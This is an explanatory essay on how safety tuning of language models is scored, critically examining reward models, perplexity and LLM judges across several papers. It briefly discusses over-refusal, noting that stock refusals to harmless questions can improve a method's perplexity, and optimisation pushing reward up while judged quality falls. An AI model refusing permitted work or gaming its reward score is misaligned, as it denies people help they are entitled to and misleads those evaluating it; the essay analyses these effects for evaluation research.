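# Reward Models, Perplexity and Human Evaluation as Measures of Language Model Quality and Safety

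## How safety-tuned language models are scored, and what makes a score valid

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on conversations. The original training text contains abuse, falsehoods and instructions for crimes, so the model can produce these too, and much research aims to prevent this.

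Safety tuning is any training or decoding method that aims to make a model's outputs less harmful. Some methods change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to predict good example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred), train a reward model on the pairs, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

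Inference-time alignment steers a model's output during generation without changing the model. The simplest method, best-of-n, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score. More elaborate methods try to sample each response with probability proportional to its probability under the original model multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward score and β is a constant. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to the original model's probabilities.

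Researchers mostly use other models to test whether safety tuning worked. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a scoring model, usually not the model that wrote the text, assigns to the tokens. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the scoring model, and papers commonly treat it as a measure of fluency. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two.

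### What three papers computed

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents an inference-time method called AdaSearch, which splits a response of up to 128 tokens into four blocks of 32. In a typical schedule, it samples 64 candidates for the first block, keeps the one with the highest reward, then samples 32 for the second block, 16 for the third and 8 for the last. These 120 blocks contain as many tokens as 30 full responses, so best-of-30 is the natural baseline. For harmlessness, the reward model is DeBERTa-v3-large-v2, a small public model with about 0.3 billion parameters.

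These results are for one base model, DeepSeek-7B, on a dataset of harmful questions. "Uniform" is the same blockwise search with 30 candidates for every block. The win rate is against the untreated model. For AdaSearch, it is averaged over three schedules that put most of the samples early.

| Method | Reward | Perplexity | Diversity | Coherence | GPT-4.1 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.18 | 37.83 | 0.74 | 0.35 | – |
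| Best-of-30 | 0.21 | 34.80 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 78.0% |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 10.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 86.7% |
| AdaSearch | 0.23 | 10.65 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 86.9% |

Reward is the average score from the same DeBERTa model that chose the blocks. Perplexity is computed with Gemma-2-9B. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, and coherence is the average similarity between neighbouring sentences, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared two answers in shuffled order with no ties allowed, and the results were averaged over three passes. The main experiments used 300 prompts. The paper calls GPT-4.1 an "expert evaluator for human preference scoring" and reports no human raters.

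Quamar and colleagues conclude from the reward and perplexity columns that AdaSearch achieves "superior alignment without sacrificing language fluency". They don't mention that its diversity and coherence are both lower than those of best-of-30. Their main idea, the uneven schedule, also explains little of the large fall in perplexity, because the uniform version has it too. The reward model and GPT-4.1 scores also rank the methods differently. Uniform search is slightly below best-of-30 on reward but almost nine points ahead on the GPT-4.1 evaluation. That reward gap is 0.01 on average over 300 prompts and may well be noise, but the 0.02 by which AdaSearch beats best-of-30 is not obviously much more than noise either.

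*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes deeper inside the model. At each token, it shifts the model's internal state towards responses with a higher predicted reward, after removing the part of the shift that would affect how the model represents ordinary, harmless prompts. The reward predictor learned from scores by UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The paper measures safety alignment by the average UltraRM-13B score over 1,000 test samples, so here too one model supplies both the training signal and the main result.

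The other columns are a repetition-based diversity score, a coherence score and a "comprehensive quality" grade from 1 to 10 by an LLM judge. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the judge's grades and human scores but doesn't describe the study behind that figure, and it includes no human evaluation of its own outputs. The abstract claims that fluency is preserved, but there is no perplexity column, and fluency is measured only as part of the judge's grade.

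The most informative result in the DNAlign paper is for a rival method, Static RE, which makes a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations. With Vicuna-7B as the base model, on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, Static RE raises average reward from 0.14 to 0.91 while the judge's quality grade falls from 5.36 to 5.05. Reward also rises and the grade falls in the other three combinations of base model and dataset. DNAlign raises both measures in all four. On some other datasets, its quality grade is slightly lower than the untreated model's, and the paper relies on the reward gains to conclude that DNAlign is better.

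Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, works on a much smaller scale. He compares four versions of OPT-350M, a small open model: the original, and ones trained with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. Each version answers 50 helpfulness prompts and 50 harmlessness prompts, which he filtered for the words "kill", "murder" or "rape". A single DeBERTa reward model scores every response. Pant reads sample outputs to choose the cut-offs, counting a response as harmful below −3 and as helpful above −2. This reading serves only to calibrate the scorer, and nobody rates the answers independently.

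By these cut-offs, the combined model is harmless 44% of the time and the untreated one 42%, a difference of one response in 50. SFT alone reaches 48%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the combined model performs best on all metrics. But the combined model has the worst average score of the four on the same harmful prompts, −3.68 against −3.60 for the untreated model. Pant also notes that the untreated model often gave empty or irrelevant answers, which received very low scores. The procedure counts an empty reply to a question about killing someone as harmful if it scores below −3, even though such a reply harms nobody.

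Two fairly typical papers both report average reward, coherence and diversity. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), whose method switches between several existing models token by token, also reports GPT-4 win rate. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) takes all three of its measures from an earlier paper on reward-guided search.

Columns with the same name can measure quite different things in different papers. "Coherence" means similarity between neighbouring sentences in AdaSearch, vocabulary overlap with a human-preferred answer in DNAlign, and similarity between prompt and response in *Reward Shaping*, where a response that copied the prompt would get the maximum score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it means low perplexity under GPT-2, which is roughly what AdaSearch calls fluency.

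Other papers score safety separately. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses LLaMA Guard 3, a classifier that checks a conversation for 14 kinds of unsafe content. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) scores helpfulness with a reward model and harm with a separate "cost" model, then checks both with an LLM judge.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used human evaluation to measure safety. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a bot during 14-turn conversations and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe, and three more people checked the labels. The researchers also measured how engaging the bots were, because a bot that always answers "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but useless.

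### The case for automatic scores

Researchers can't rely on human judgment for much of this work. AdaSearch needs 120 reward scores to produce a single answer, and no person could supply them during generation. The evaluation in the paper's appendix is also large, covering eight base models, four datasets and seven schedules at 300 prompts each, or about 67,000 pairs of answers. At a minute a pair, one reader would need about 1,120 hours to judge them all once. Without automatic scores, most of those comparisons would not have been made, and a weak schedule that looked good on one model might have gone unnoticed.

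Automatic scores are also repeatable. A fixed reward model gives the same text the same score every time, whereas human raters get tired and their standards drift. When two versions of a system answer the same prompts, any difference in score comes from the texts, so small changes become visible. This let Dang and colleagues tune two settings of their method across a whole grid, using differences that a panel of people would struggle to detect. Pant also argues for reward models over commercial LLM judges on practical grounds, because they run without usage limits and their results don't depend on a proprietary service.

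Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, surveys research on reward models and evaluation metrics and finds that both already outperform non-expert human raters in many cases. He argues more broadly that reward models and metrics are the same kind of model, one that takes in text and returns a measure of how good it is, and that researchers should test them with the same rigour.

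The last advantage is that scores can be compared across papers that use the same scorer, but only if the prompts, length limits and scale also match. Pant appears to use the same DeBERTa reward model as Quamar and colleagues, yet Pant's averages run from about −3.7 to −1.2, while theirs, on harmful questions, run from 0.18 to 0.23. Different prompts and base models explain some of the gap, and a rescaling of the raw score may explain the rest.

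### What would make a score valid

A score is valid to the degree that evidence supports reading it as a measure of the property it is named for. Validity depends on how the score is used, so a reward model's scores can be valid for ranking summaries but not for ranking refusals.

One test of a score's validity is whether it agrees with a trusted criterion, usually careful human judgement. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs of translations where human raters had scored one higher. It did well from English into Chinese, matching the raters' preference 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It did poorly from Chinese into English, matching their preference 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o and 50% for random guessing.

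A score has to be checked against a criterion that is independent of it. Quamar and colleagues show that the reward for a partial response correlates with the reward for the finished one, up to 0.97 by the third block. This supports using the reward model on fragments, but it doesn't show whether the final score is right. Agreement between two automatic scorers is better evidence, but it can still mislead. The Lagrangian paper reports that its reward and cost models rank systems broadly as GPT-4o-mini does. In Gehrmann's test of whether summaries stick to their source, however, two advanced models may have made the same mistakes, since they agreed with each other 89% of the time (human raters agreed 73% of the time) but did worse than a metric trained for the task.

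Evidence that a score is valid can also come from how well it predicts later outcomes. For example, a safety score measured before a chatbot's release should predict how often the chatbot gives users harmful answers afterwards. Reward models can be tested in a similar way, since their benchmark results should predict the quality of the language models trained with them. Gehrmann describes the correlation between the two as poor.

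A valid score should also not depend on irrelevant features, so padding an answer with empty sentences should not raise its grade. Gehrmann lists length, confident tone, style and order of presentation among the features known to sway automatic scorers. Quamar and colleagues shuffle the answers, which deals with order, but they instruct GPT-4.1 to "strongly" prefer the longer and more detailed of two correct maths answers. They may want detail, but the win rate then partly measures length.

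A score must stay valid when a method optimises for it, and this is the hardest requirement for this literature to meet. A score may track quality on ordinary text but stop doing so once a method searches for text that scores highly. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The Static RE results look like an example, since reward rises as judged quality falls, but they don't prove it because the judge is another automatic scorer and could be wrong. Evidence from ordinary text can't show whether a score is still valid under optimisation, so researchers have to check it again on the optimised outputs.

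### Single texts and whole systems

A metric can also agree with human judgement at one level but not at another. *Item-level agreement* means the metric ranks individual texts, such as two answers to the same prompt, as people do. *System-level agreement* means it ranks whole models by their average scores as people do. The table below uses invented scores for two systems, A and B, on three prompts.

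| | Human A | Human B | Metric 1 A | Metric 1 B | Metric 2 A | Metric 2 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompt 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

People prefer B on average, and Metric 1 also gives B the higher average score. But on every prompt, Metric 1 gives the higher score to the answer people like less, and its average favors B only because of one extreme score on the third prompt. Metric 2 agrees with people on every prompt, yet its average favors A because it exaggerates A's win on the third.

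Real metrics are rarely this extreme, but Gehrmann notes that item-level and system-level agreement do not always occur together. Best-of-n needs item-level agreement because it chooses among answers to one prompt, while a results table needs system-level agreement because it compares systems. AdaSearch uses one reward model for both purposes, and evidence that the model is valid for one would not show that it is valid for the other.

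### Four claims to test

Quamar and colleagues conclude that alignment improved with no loss of fluency. This conclusion rests on several claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

- **Lower perplexity means more fluent text.** People would have to find the low-perplexity outputs more natural. Dull or repetitive text that happens to be easy to predict would count against the claim.
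- **Higher reward means a better response.** This has to hold for answers to the same prompt if the reward model is to choose between them, and it has to go on holding after a method has pushed the score up.
- **Higher reward means a safer response.** A reward model trained on general preferences folds helpfulness, style and harmlessness into one number, so a rise could come from any of them. Pant's empty answers already tell against the simplest version, in which a low score means harm.
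- **Reward and perplexity together leave nothing important unmeasured.** One counterexample is enough to sink this. Diversity is an obvious candidate, since it is a property of a set of outputs and both scores look at one text at a time.

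## Perplexity and fluency

The claim that AdaSearch doesn't sacrifice fluency is based on its low perplexity, 10.65 compared with 34.80 for best-of-30. To judge whether this supports the claim, we need to know what affects perplexity, starting with how it is calculated.

For each token in a text, the calculation uses only the probability that the scoring model gave that token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens, t₁ to tₘ:

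perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Equivalently, one can multiply the m probabilities together, take the m-th root and divide 1 by the result. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token in the text had probability 1. A perplexity of 10 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Repetition can make a text worse while improving its perplexity score. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, the fourth root of that is about 0.354, and the perplexity is about 2.83. If the program that wrote the text then adds four repeated tokens, each so predictable that the scoring model gives it a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of all eight tokens is about 1.77, an improvement of more than a third.

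### Testing a model and testing a text

Researchers use this formula in two different experiments and call both results perplexity. In the first, they compare models on the same held-out text, which is human writing that none of the models saw in training. The model with the lowest perplexity is the one that predicts human writing best. In the second, they use a single scoring model to compare texts that other models have generated. A low perplexity then means that the text is predictable to that scoring model. Concluding that the text is also well written requires a further assumption.

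AdaSearch's perplexity figure comes from scoring generated text. Held-out text is an unlikely source because AdaSearch never changes DeepSeek-7B's weights, so the model on its own predicts human writing equally well before and after the search.

The best-known evidence that perplexity tracks human opinion, however, comes from held-out text. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana et al., 2020) reports the held-out perplexity of several versions of Meena, a Google chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with each version and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of those two marks rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, with perplexity accounting for 93% of the variation between versions (R² = 0.93).

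The result is strong and covers more than fluency, since a grammatical reply can still make no sense. But each data point is a whole model, and the models are closely related. The result supports choosing the version of Meena that best predicts human conversation, but gives no reason to score Meena's replies with a second model and prefer the ones it assigns high probability.

### Why probable text can be bad text

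Low perplexity on held-out text doesn't guarantee that a model writes well. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains why, mainly for images, but the argument also applies to text. Suppose a program chooses at random how to write each passage, producing gibberish with 99% probability and using a good language model otherwise. The program still gives any human passage at least 1% of the probability that the good model gives it. Its perplexity is therefore less than 5% higher than the good model's on a passage of 100 tokens, and less than 0.5% higher on a passage of 1,000 tokens.

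A model can also produce fluent text and still have high perplexity. For example, a program that recites passages from its training data has very high perplexity on held-out text because it assigns almost no probability to new passages.

Holtzman and colleagues found a similar gap in generated text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They compared beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, with nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Nucleus sampling produced less probable text, but it read better than the bland, repetitive text from beam search.

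A biased coin shows why text with the lowest perplexity can look unlike human writing. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.67. An ordinary run has about 60 heads and a perplexity of about 1.96. The run of 100 heads has the lower perplexity, but it looks much less like the result of real tosses. Human writing resembles the ordinary run in that it mixes predictable words with unpredictable ones, partly because a sentence that readers could complete themselves would tell them nothing.

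Human text often has higher perplexity than a model's own. Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, compared human film reviews, news articles, encyclopaedia entries and scientific abstracts with passages that a model wrote on the same subjects. Under a 3-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, the human texts had an average perplexity of 17.67 and the model's own had 4.17. For film reviews, the figures were 28.02 and 2.93. Low perplexity can't be equated with fluency, because that would make the human reviews almost ten times less fluent than those of a small language model.

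The model that scored the texts in this comparison also wrote the machine-generated ones, which probably exaggerates the gap. The gap was much smaller with the older GPT-2, and on news articles the human text scored slightly better than GPT-2's own. Still, the figures suggest that perplexity under a modern chatbot partly measures how much a text resembles chatbot writing.

### A proof about choosing between models

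*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind, challenges perplexity in the setting that should suit it best, choosing between models when a correct answer exists. In the main task, a model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string. The researchers compute perplexity from the probabilities that the model gives the correct bits.

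Their proof covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, provided that the model's encoding of token positions meets a mathematical condition called compactness, which they say most common encodings do. The model must always output its most probable bit and never give a bit a probability of zero. The proof also assumes that there is an infinite string for which the model correctly copies every prefix (the string's first n bits, for any n), giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

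Under these conditions, for every sufficiently large N, there is another string of N bits that the model copies incorrectly, even though the model's log-perplexity on that string is below −log(1 − γ) plus an arbitrarily small margin. If the model is completely certain about the first string (γ = 0), its perplexity on the strings it copies incorrectly approaches 1, a perfect score.

The second string is the first with one bit flipped. Pasten and colleagues (2025) had proved that such a transformer gives nearly identical outputs for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. One bit is a tiny share of a long string, so the model goes on producing the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That mistake adds one very low probability to the perplexity calculation, which averages over all N bits. If 999 of 1,000 bits have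 probability 0.999 and the wrong one has 0.001, the perplexity is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 if all 1,000 had probability 0.999.

Veličković and colleagues looked for the effect in a small transformer trained on copying and in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model prompted to copy. One string was all zeros, and the other was all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of correctly copying the second one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, so the researchers drew trend lines to show the pattern. Language models are also known to be bad at counting, so a long row of zeros is close to a worst case. The results support the mechanism but don't show how often it matters for ordinary text.

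The second part of the paper drops the long strings and looks at single yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model is right a fraction a of the time and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is then

−a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

and one can draw curves joining all the combinations of accuracy and confidence that have equal perplexity. Confident mistakes are expensive. A model that is right 70% of the time with confidence 0.7 has a perplexity of about 1.84. One that is right 80% of the time with confidence 0.95 has about 1.90, so perplexity favours the less accurate model. The second model would need an accuracy of about 81% to draw level.

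A more accurate model can also have worse perplexity if it is less confident. A model that is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.6 has a perplexity of about 1.74, while one that is right 85% of the time with confidence 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.54.

To see whether this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to detect whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy of it every 100 training steps. On new strings no longer than those in training (up to 16 bits), accuracy and log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the copy with the lowest perplexity worked well. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

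These results concern choosing between models, not rating prose, where there is no single correct next word, so the proof is not evidence against AdaSearch's fluency figure. The point about averaging still applies. In a response of 128 tokens, one wrong word that ruins the meaning counts for 1/128 of the total, the same as a comma.

### What moves the score of a text

The most direct test of perplexity as a score for texts is to damage good writing and see whether the score rises or falls. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, using 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of well-reviewed Wikipedia articles. They repeated the end of each passage and recalculated its perplexity with GPT-2 large, which was already an old model at the time.

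| Change to each passage | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token repeated nine times | 36 | 0.5% |
| Last five tokens repeated once | 50 | 39% |
| Last five tokens repeated twelve times | 8.35 | 0% |
| Last ten tokens repeated twelve times | 4.84 | 0% |

None of the 2,786 passages got a worse perplexity score when their last five tokens were repeated twelve times, even though the repetition ruined the text. Perplexity is calculated from the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, another repetition is the most likely continuation. The calculation does not measure whether the text should have started repeating.

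The row for a single repeated token is more favourable to perplexity than Wang and colleagues allow. Perplexity rose for 70% of the passages, although the mean fell from 412 to 235, which they count as a failure. GPT-2 usually assigned a higher perplexity to text with a brief repetition, but stopped doing so when the repetition became a loop. The mean fell because a few passages with enormous perplexities dominate it. The standard deviation of the original scores was 3,546, more than eight times their mean. In any table of average perplexities, including those in safety papers, a few odd texts can move the average against the trend in all the others. A median, or the average of the log-perplexities, would be much more reliable.

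Wang and colleagues also removed the final punctuation mark from each passage, a change a reader would barely notice. Mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. The starting figure differs because they filtered the passages differently. Extreme scores may explain much of this rise too. Perplexity rose in only 12.5% of passages, if the paper's column for that share means the same here as in the repetition test.

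Length also affected perplexity. Many passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. The first words of any text are hard to predict because nothing comes before them, and in a short text they make up a large share of the average. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 together. A safety method that makes answers longer can therefore lower their perplexity without improving the sentences.

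*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* uses GPT-2 for its coherence score, although GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards. A better scoring model is unlikely to penalise text that repeats in a loop, because better models are better at predicting what comes next, and such text is about the easiest to predict.

Tests with newer scoring models support this. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, studied short texts that explain a prediction to a lay reader, such as why a program rated a loan applicant a good credit risk. Some came from templates that list the relevant facts in nearly identical sentences, and GPT-4.1 wrote the others as prose. On the credit data, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two template methods average perplexities of 4.30 and 4.48, and the five methods that used GPT-4.1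 averages from 8.95 to 13.40. Nobody rated these texts for fluency, so the study doesn't show how far the scores depart from readers' opinions, but it would be odd if readers found the templates twice as fluent as the prose.

The length effect also appears in the newer model. One list-like explanation had a perplexity of 491 after its first sentence and 4.65 after its sixth.

A fluent text can still be incoherent, if its sentences don't follow from one another, or irrelevant, if it doesn't answer the prompt. Cedro and Martens also tested how perplexity responds to coherence by shuffling the sentences of explanations. Shuffling an explanation in connected prose raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, so perplexity does respond to coherence, at least within one text. Shuffling a list-like explanation raised its perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, which is still far lower, and so better, than the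 score of the connected prose in its proper order.

A paragraph of tautologies about how "the outcome is what it is" had a perplexity of 17.37, close to the 15.10 of the real explanation. That score is arguably reasonable for a measure of fluency, since the paragraph is grammatical, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the paragraph explains anything.

The study closest to safety tuning is *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). Conditioning here means making a model mention a concept, such as carrots, or avoid one, such as toxic language. The study compares prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering, which changes the model's internal state during generation, as DNAlign and Static RE do. Steering studies commonly use perplexity to check that the text is still fluent.

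Macocco and colleagues applied these methods to four models, each with and without instruction tuning, and generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each combination of model, method and concept. They computed perplexity with OLMo2-13B and used the larger OLMo2-32B to grade fluency from 0 to 2. To check the grades, they rated about 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which system had produced them. Their fluency grades matched OLMo2-32B's for 1,004 of the 1,188 continuations in the final comparison.

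Across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero, so the two measures did not agree at the system level. With only 48 points, a real correlation of up to about 0.28 in either direction could have gone undetected, but even that would be far too weak to justify substituting one measure for the other.

Perplexity was misleading in both directions. Steering often made a model repeat the target concept, which lowered perplexity, while fine-tuning often produced ornate, original sentences, which raised it. Of the five continuations printed as examples, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, only repeats "carrots are carrot". A very plain description of the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A has the next lowest, 5.15. A graceful sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun has a perplexity of 17.47, and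 the short question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has 50.31. Five examples prove little by themselves, but they fit the zero correlation and what Wang and colleagues found with GPT-2.

The type-token ratio, a much cruder measure, did better. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and its correlation with judged fluency was 0.81. It worked because the main fault in these texts was repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect the subtler damage that better methods might do.

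They also suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models. That could be true of held-out perplexity, as with Meena, but the suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own result for generated text, which came from comparing whole systems.

### Where perplexity agrees with readers

Perplexity has done well as a score for texts in at least one broad comparison. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) used eight datasets in which people had rated summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems on 34 criteria. Several language models graded the same texts, with instructions ranging from a bare request for a quality score to a full marking scheme. The study also computed each text's perplexity given the task, using the models whose probabilities were accessible.

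Perplexity, which needs no prompt or marking scheme, correlated better with human ratings than prompted LLM judges did on the textual qualities it is supposed to measure, such as fluency and readability. Its average correlation on these criteria was 0.51, against 0.44 for the judges. For the fluency of news summaries, perplexity reached 0.43, while the judges got about 0.31 however detailed their instructions were. For readability, perplexity reached 0.73 and the judges at most 0.34.

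One strange figure raises the average, a correlation of exactly 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings of harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that this reflects how strongly fine-tuning discourages harmful text. A perfect correlation with human ratings more often means that there were very few data points or very little variation among them. Without harmlessness, the average correlation for perplexity over the other six criteria that they list separately is 0.47, slightly higher than the averages for the three kinds of prompt, which are between 0.42 and 0.45.

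Perplexity also did worse than the judges on naturalness, which is close to what many people mean by fluency, with a correlation of 0.27 against about 0.46. It did even worse on relevance, where people rated whether a reply in a conversation used the facts supplied. Its correlation with those ratings was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the model, although the calculation took the task into account. GPT-4 Turbo reached up to 0.37 on the same ratings. Across all the criteria, GPT-4 Turbo with a full marking scheme reached 0.47, while no model's perplexity got above 0.33.

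These results don't really contradict the zero correlation that Macocco and colleagues found. The news summaries came from systems built before 2021, some of which made obvious grammatical mistakes, and the fluency ratings covered grammar, spelling and sentence structure. Such mistakes raise perplexity by adding improbable tokens. In the steering experiments, the typical fault was text that repeated in a loop, which lowers perplexity. So the correlation between perplexity and fluency depends heavily on the kind of mistakes in the texts.

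### An alarm for broken text

Perplexity is useful for catching incoherent text. If a steering method changes a model so much that it outputs scrambled words, fragments of code or a jumble of languages, most tokens will be improbable and perplexity will rise sharply. It takes little compute, so a developer can measure it on every output of every version and have people look at the outliers. This works best if the scoring model stays the same and the texts are similar in length and subject, because all three affect the score.

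Unusually low perplexity should also raise concern. Evaluators should compare scores with the normal range for acceptable text of the same kind, such as the untreated model's good answers or human answers to the same prompts. A score far above that range suggests garbled text, and one far below it suggests repetition or boilerplate. Papers that mark perplexity with a downward arrow, as if lower were always better, count a drop caused by repetition as an improvement.

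Once every system writes grammatically, perplexity has little left to say about fluency. Suppose a response of 128 tokens has a perplexity of 10.65, and one grammatical slip replaces a token of probability 0.1 with one of probability 0.0001. The perplexity rises to about 11.2. Changes of subject, length or style easily move it by more than that, as the carrot examples show. Two competent systems will still get different scores, but the difference will mostly reflect what they write about and how conventionally they write it. (Whether a high score might then be a sign of originality is a separate matter.)

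Safety tuning also complicates perplexity comparisons because it makes models refuse. Chatbots have produced enormous numbers of sentences like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and many have ended up in the training data of later models. After the first word or two, the rest is almost certain. If a scoring model hypothetically gave the opening token a probability of 0.05 and each of the next nine 0.95, the whole refusal would have a perplexity of about 1.4. Refusals would probably be much less predictable to GPT-2, which is older than modern chatbots. But with a recent scoring model, if a method's answers were ordinary text with a perplexity of 35, replacing 30% of them with refusals like this would lower the average to about 25 without making any other answer more fluent. If the questions were harmless, the method's perplexity score would improve because of over-refusal.

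AdaSearch's much lower perplexity could come from better prose, stock phrases or repetition. If about a third of the tokens in a typical best-of-30 answer were replaced by boilerplate tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its perplexity would fall by the same amount. AdaSearch's lower diversity is consistent with more repetition or more stock wording. GPT-4.1 usually preferred AdaSearch's answers to the untreated model's, so outright loops are unlikely to be common, but on harmful questions a judge may well prefer a polite refusal too, even if its wording is stock. Someone would have to read the answers to find the cause.

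## What a reward model's score means

AdaSearch bases its claim of better alignment on an average reward of 0.23, compared with 0.21 for best-of-30. Whether this 0.02 gap is large depends on what the scores measure, which depends on how developers train reward models.

### From preferences to scores

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, in which one response is labeled as chosen and the other as rejected, but neither has a numerical score. They start with a language model and replace its last layer, which computes probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single score. The scores are arbitrary at first, and training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

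This requires a rule that links scores to preferences, and most developers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give its usual form. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of r₁ − r₂, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

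The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that this rule gives to the rater's actual choice:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The rater's choice then has a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with a push proportional to one minus the probability. The push is therefore largest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. It is 0.73 for the swapped scores, 0.27 for the original scores, and only 0.02 when the chosen response leads by 4.

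The gap between two scores for one prompt estimates how reliably raters would choose one response over the other. If 60% of raters want a detailed answer and 40% want a short one, the loss is lowest when the detailed answer's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the gap doesn't measure how much better the preferred response is. If nearly all raters reject one answer for its spelling mistakes and another because it recommends a fatal dose, the model should learn equally large gaps for both.

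### The missing zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves it unchanged, and the constant can differ for every prompt, say 5 for every answer to a question about cooking and −3 for every answer to a question about tax. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no amount of preference data can determine these constants.

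Average rewards can be compared only between systems that answered the same prompts and were scored by the same reward model. Suppose system A scores 2 and 1 on two prompts and system B scores 1 and 0, so A leads by 1 on average. If we add 10 to both scores for the first prompt, the averages become 6.5 and 5.5, and A still leads by 1. But if A had answered only the first prompt and B only the second, the same addition would have raised A's lead from 2 to 12.

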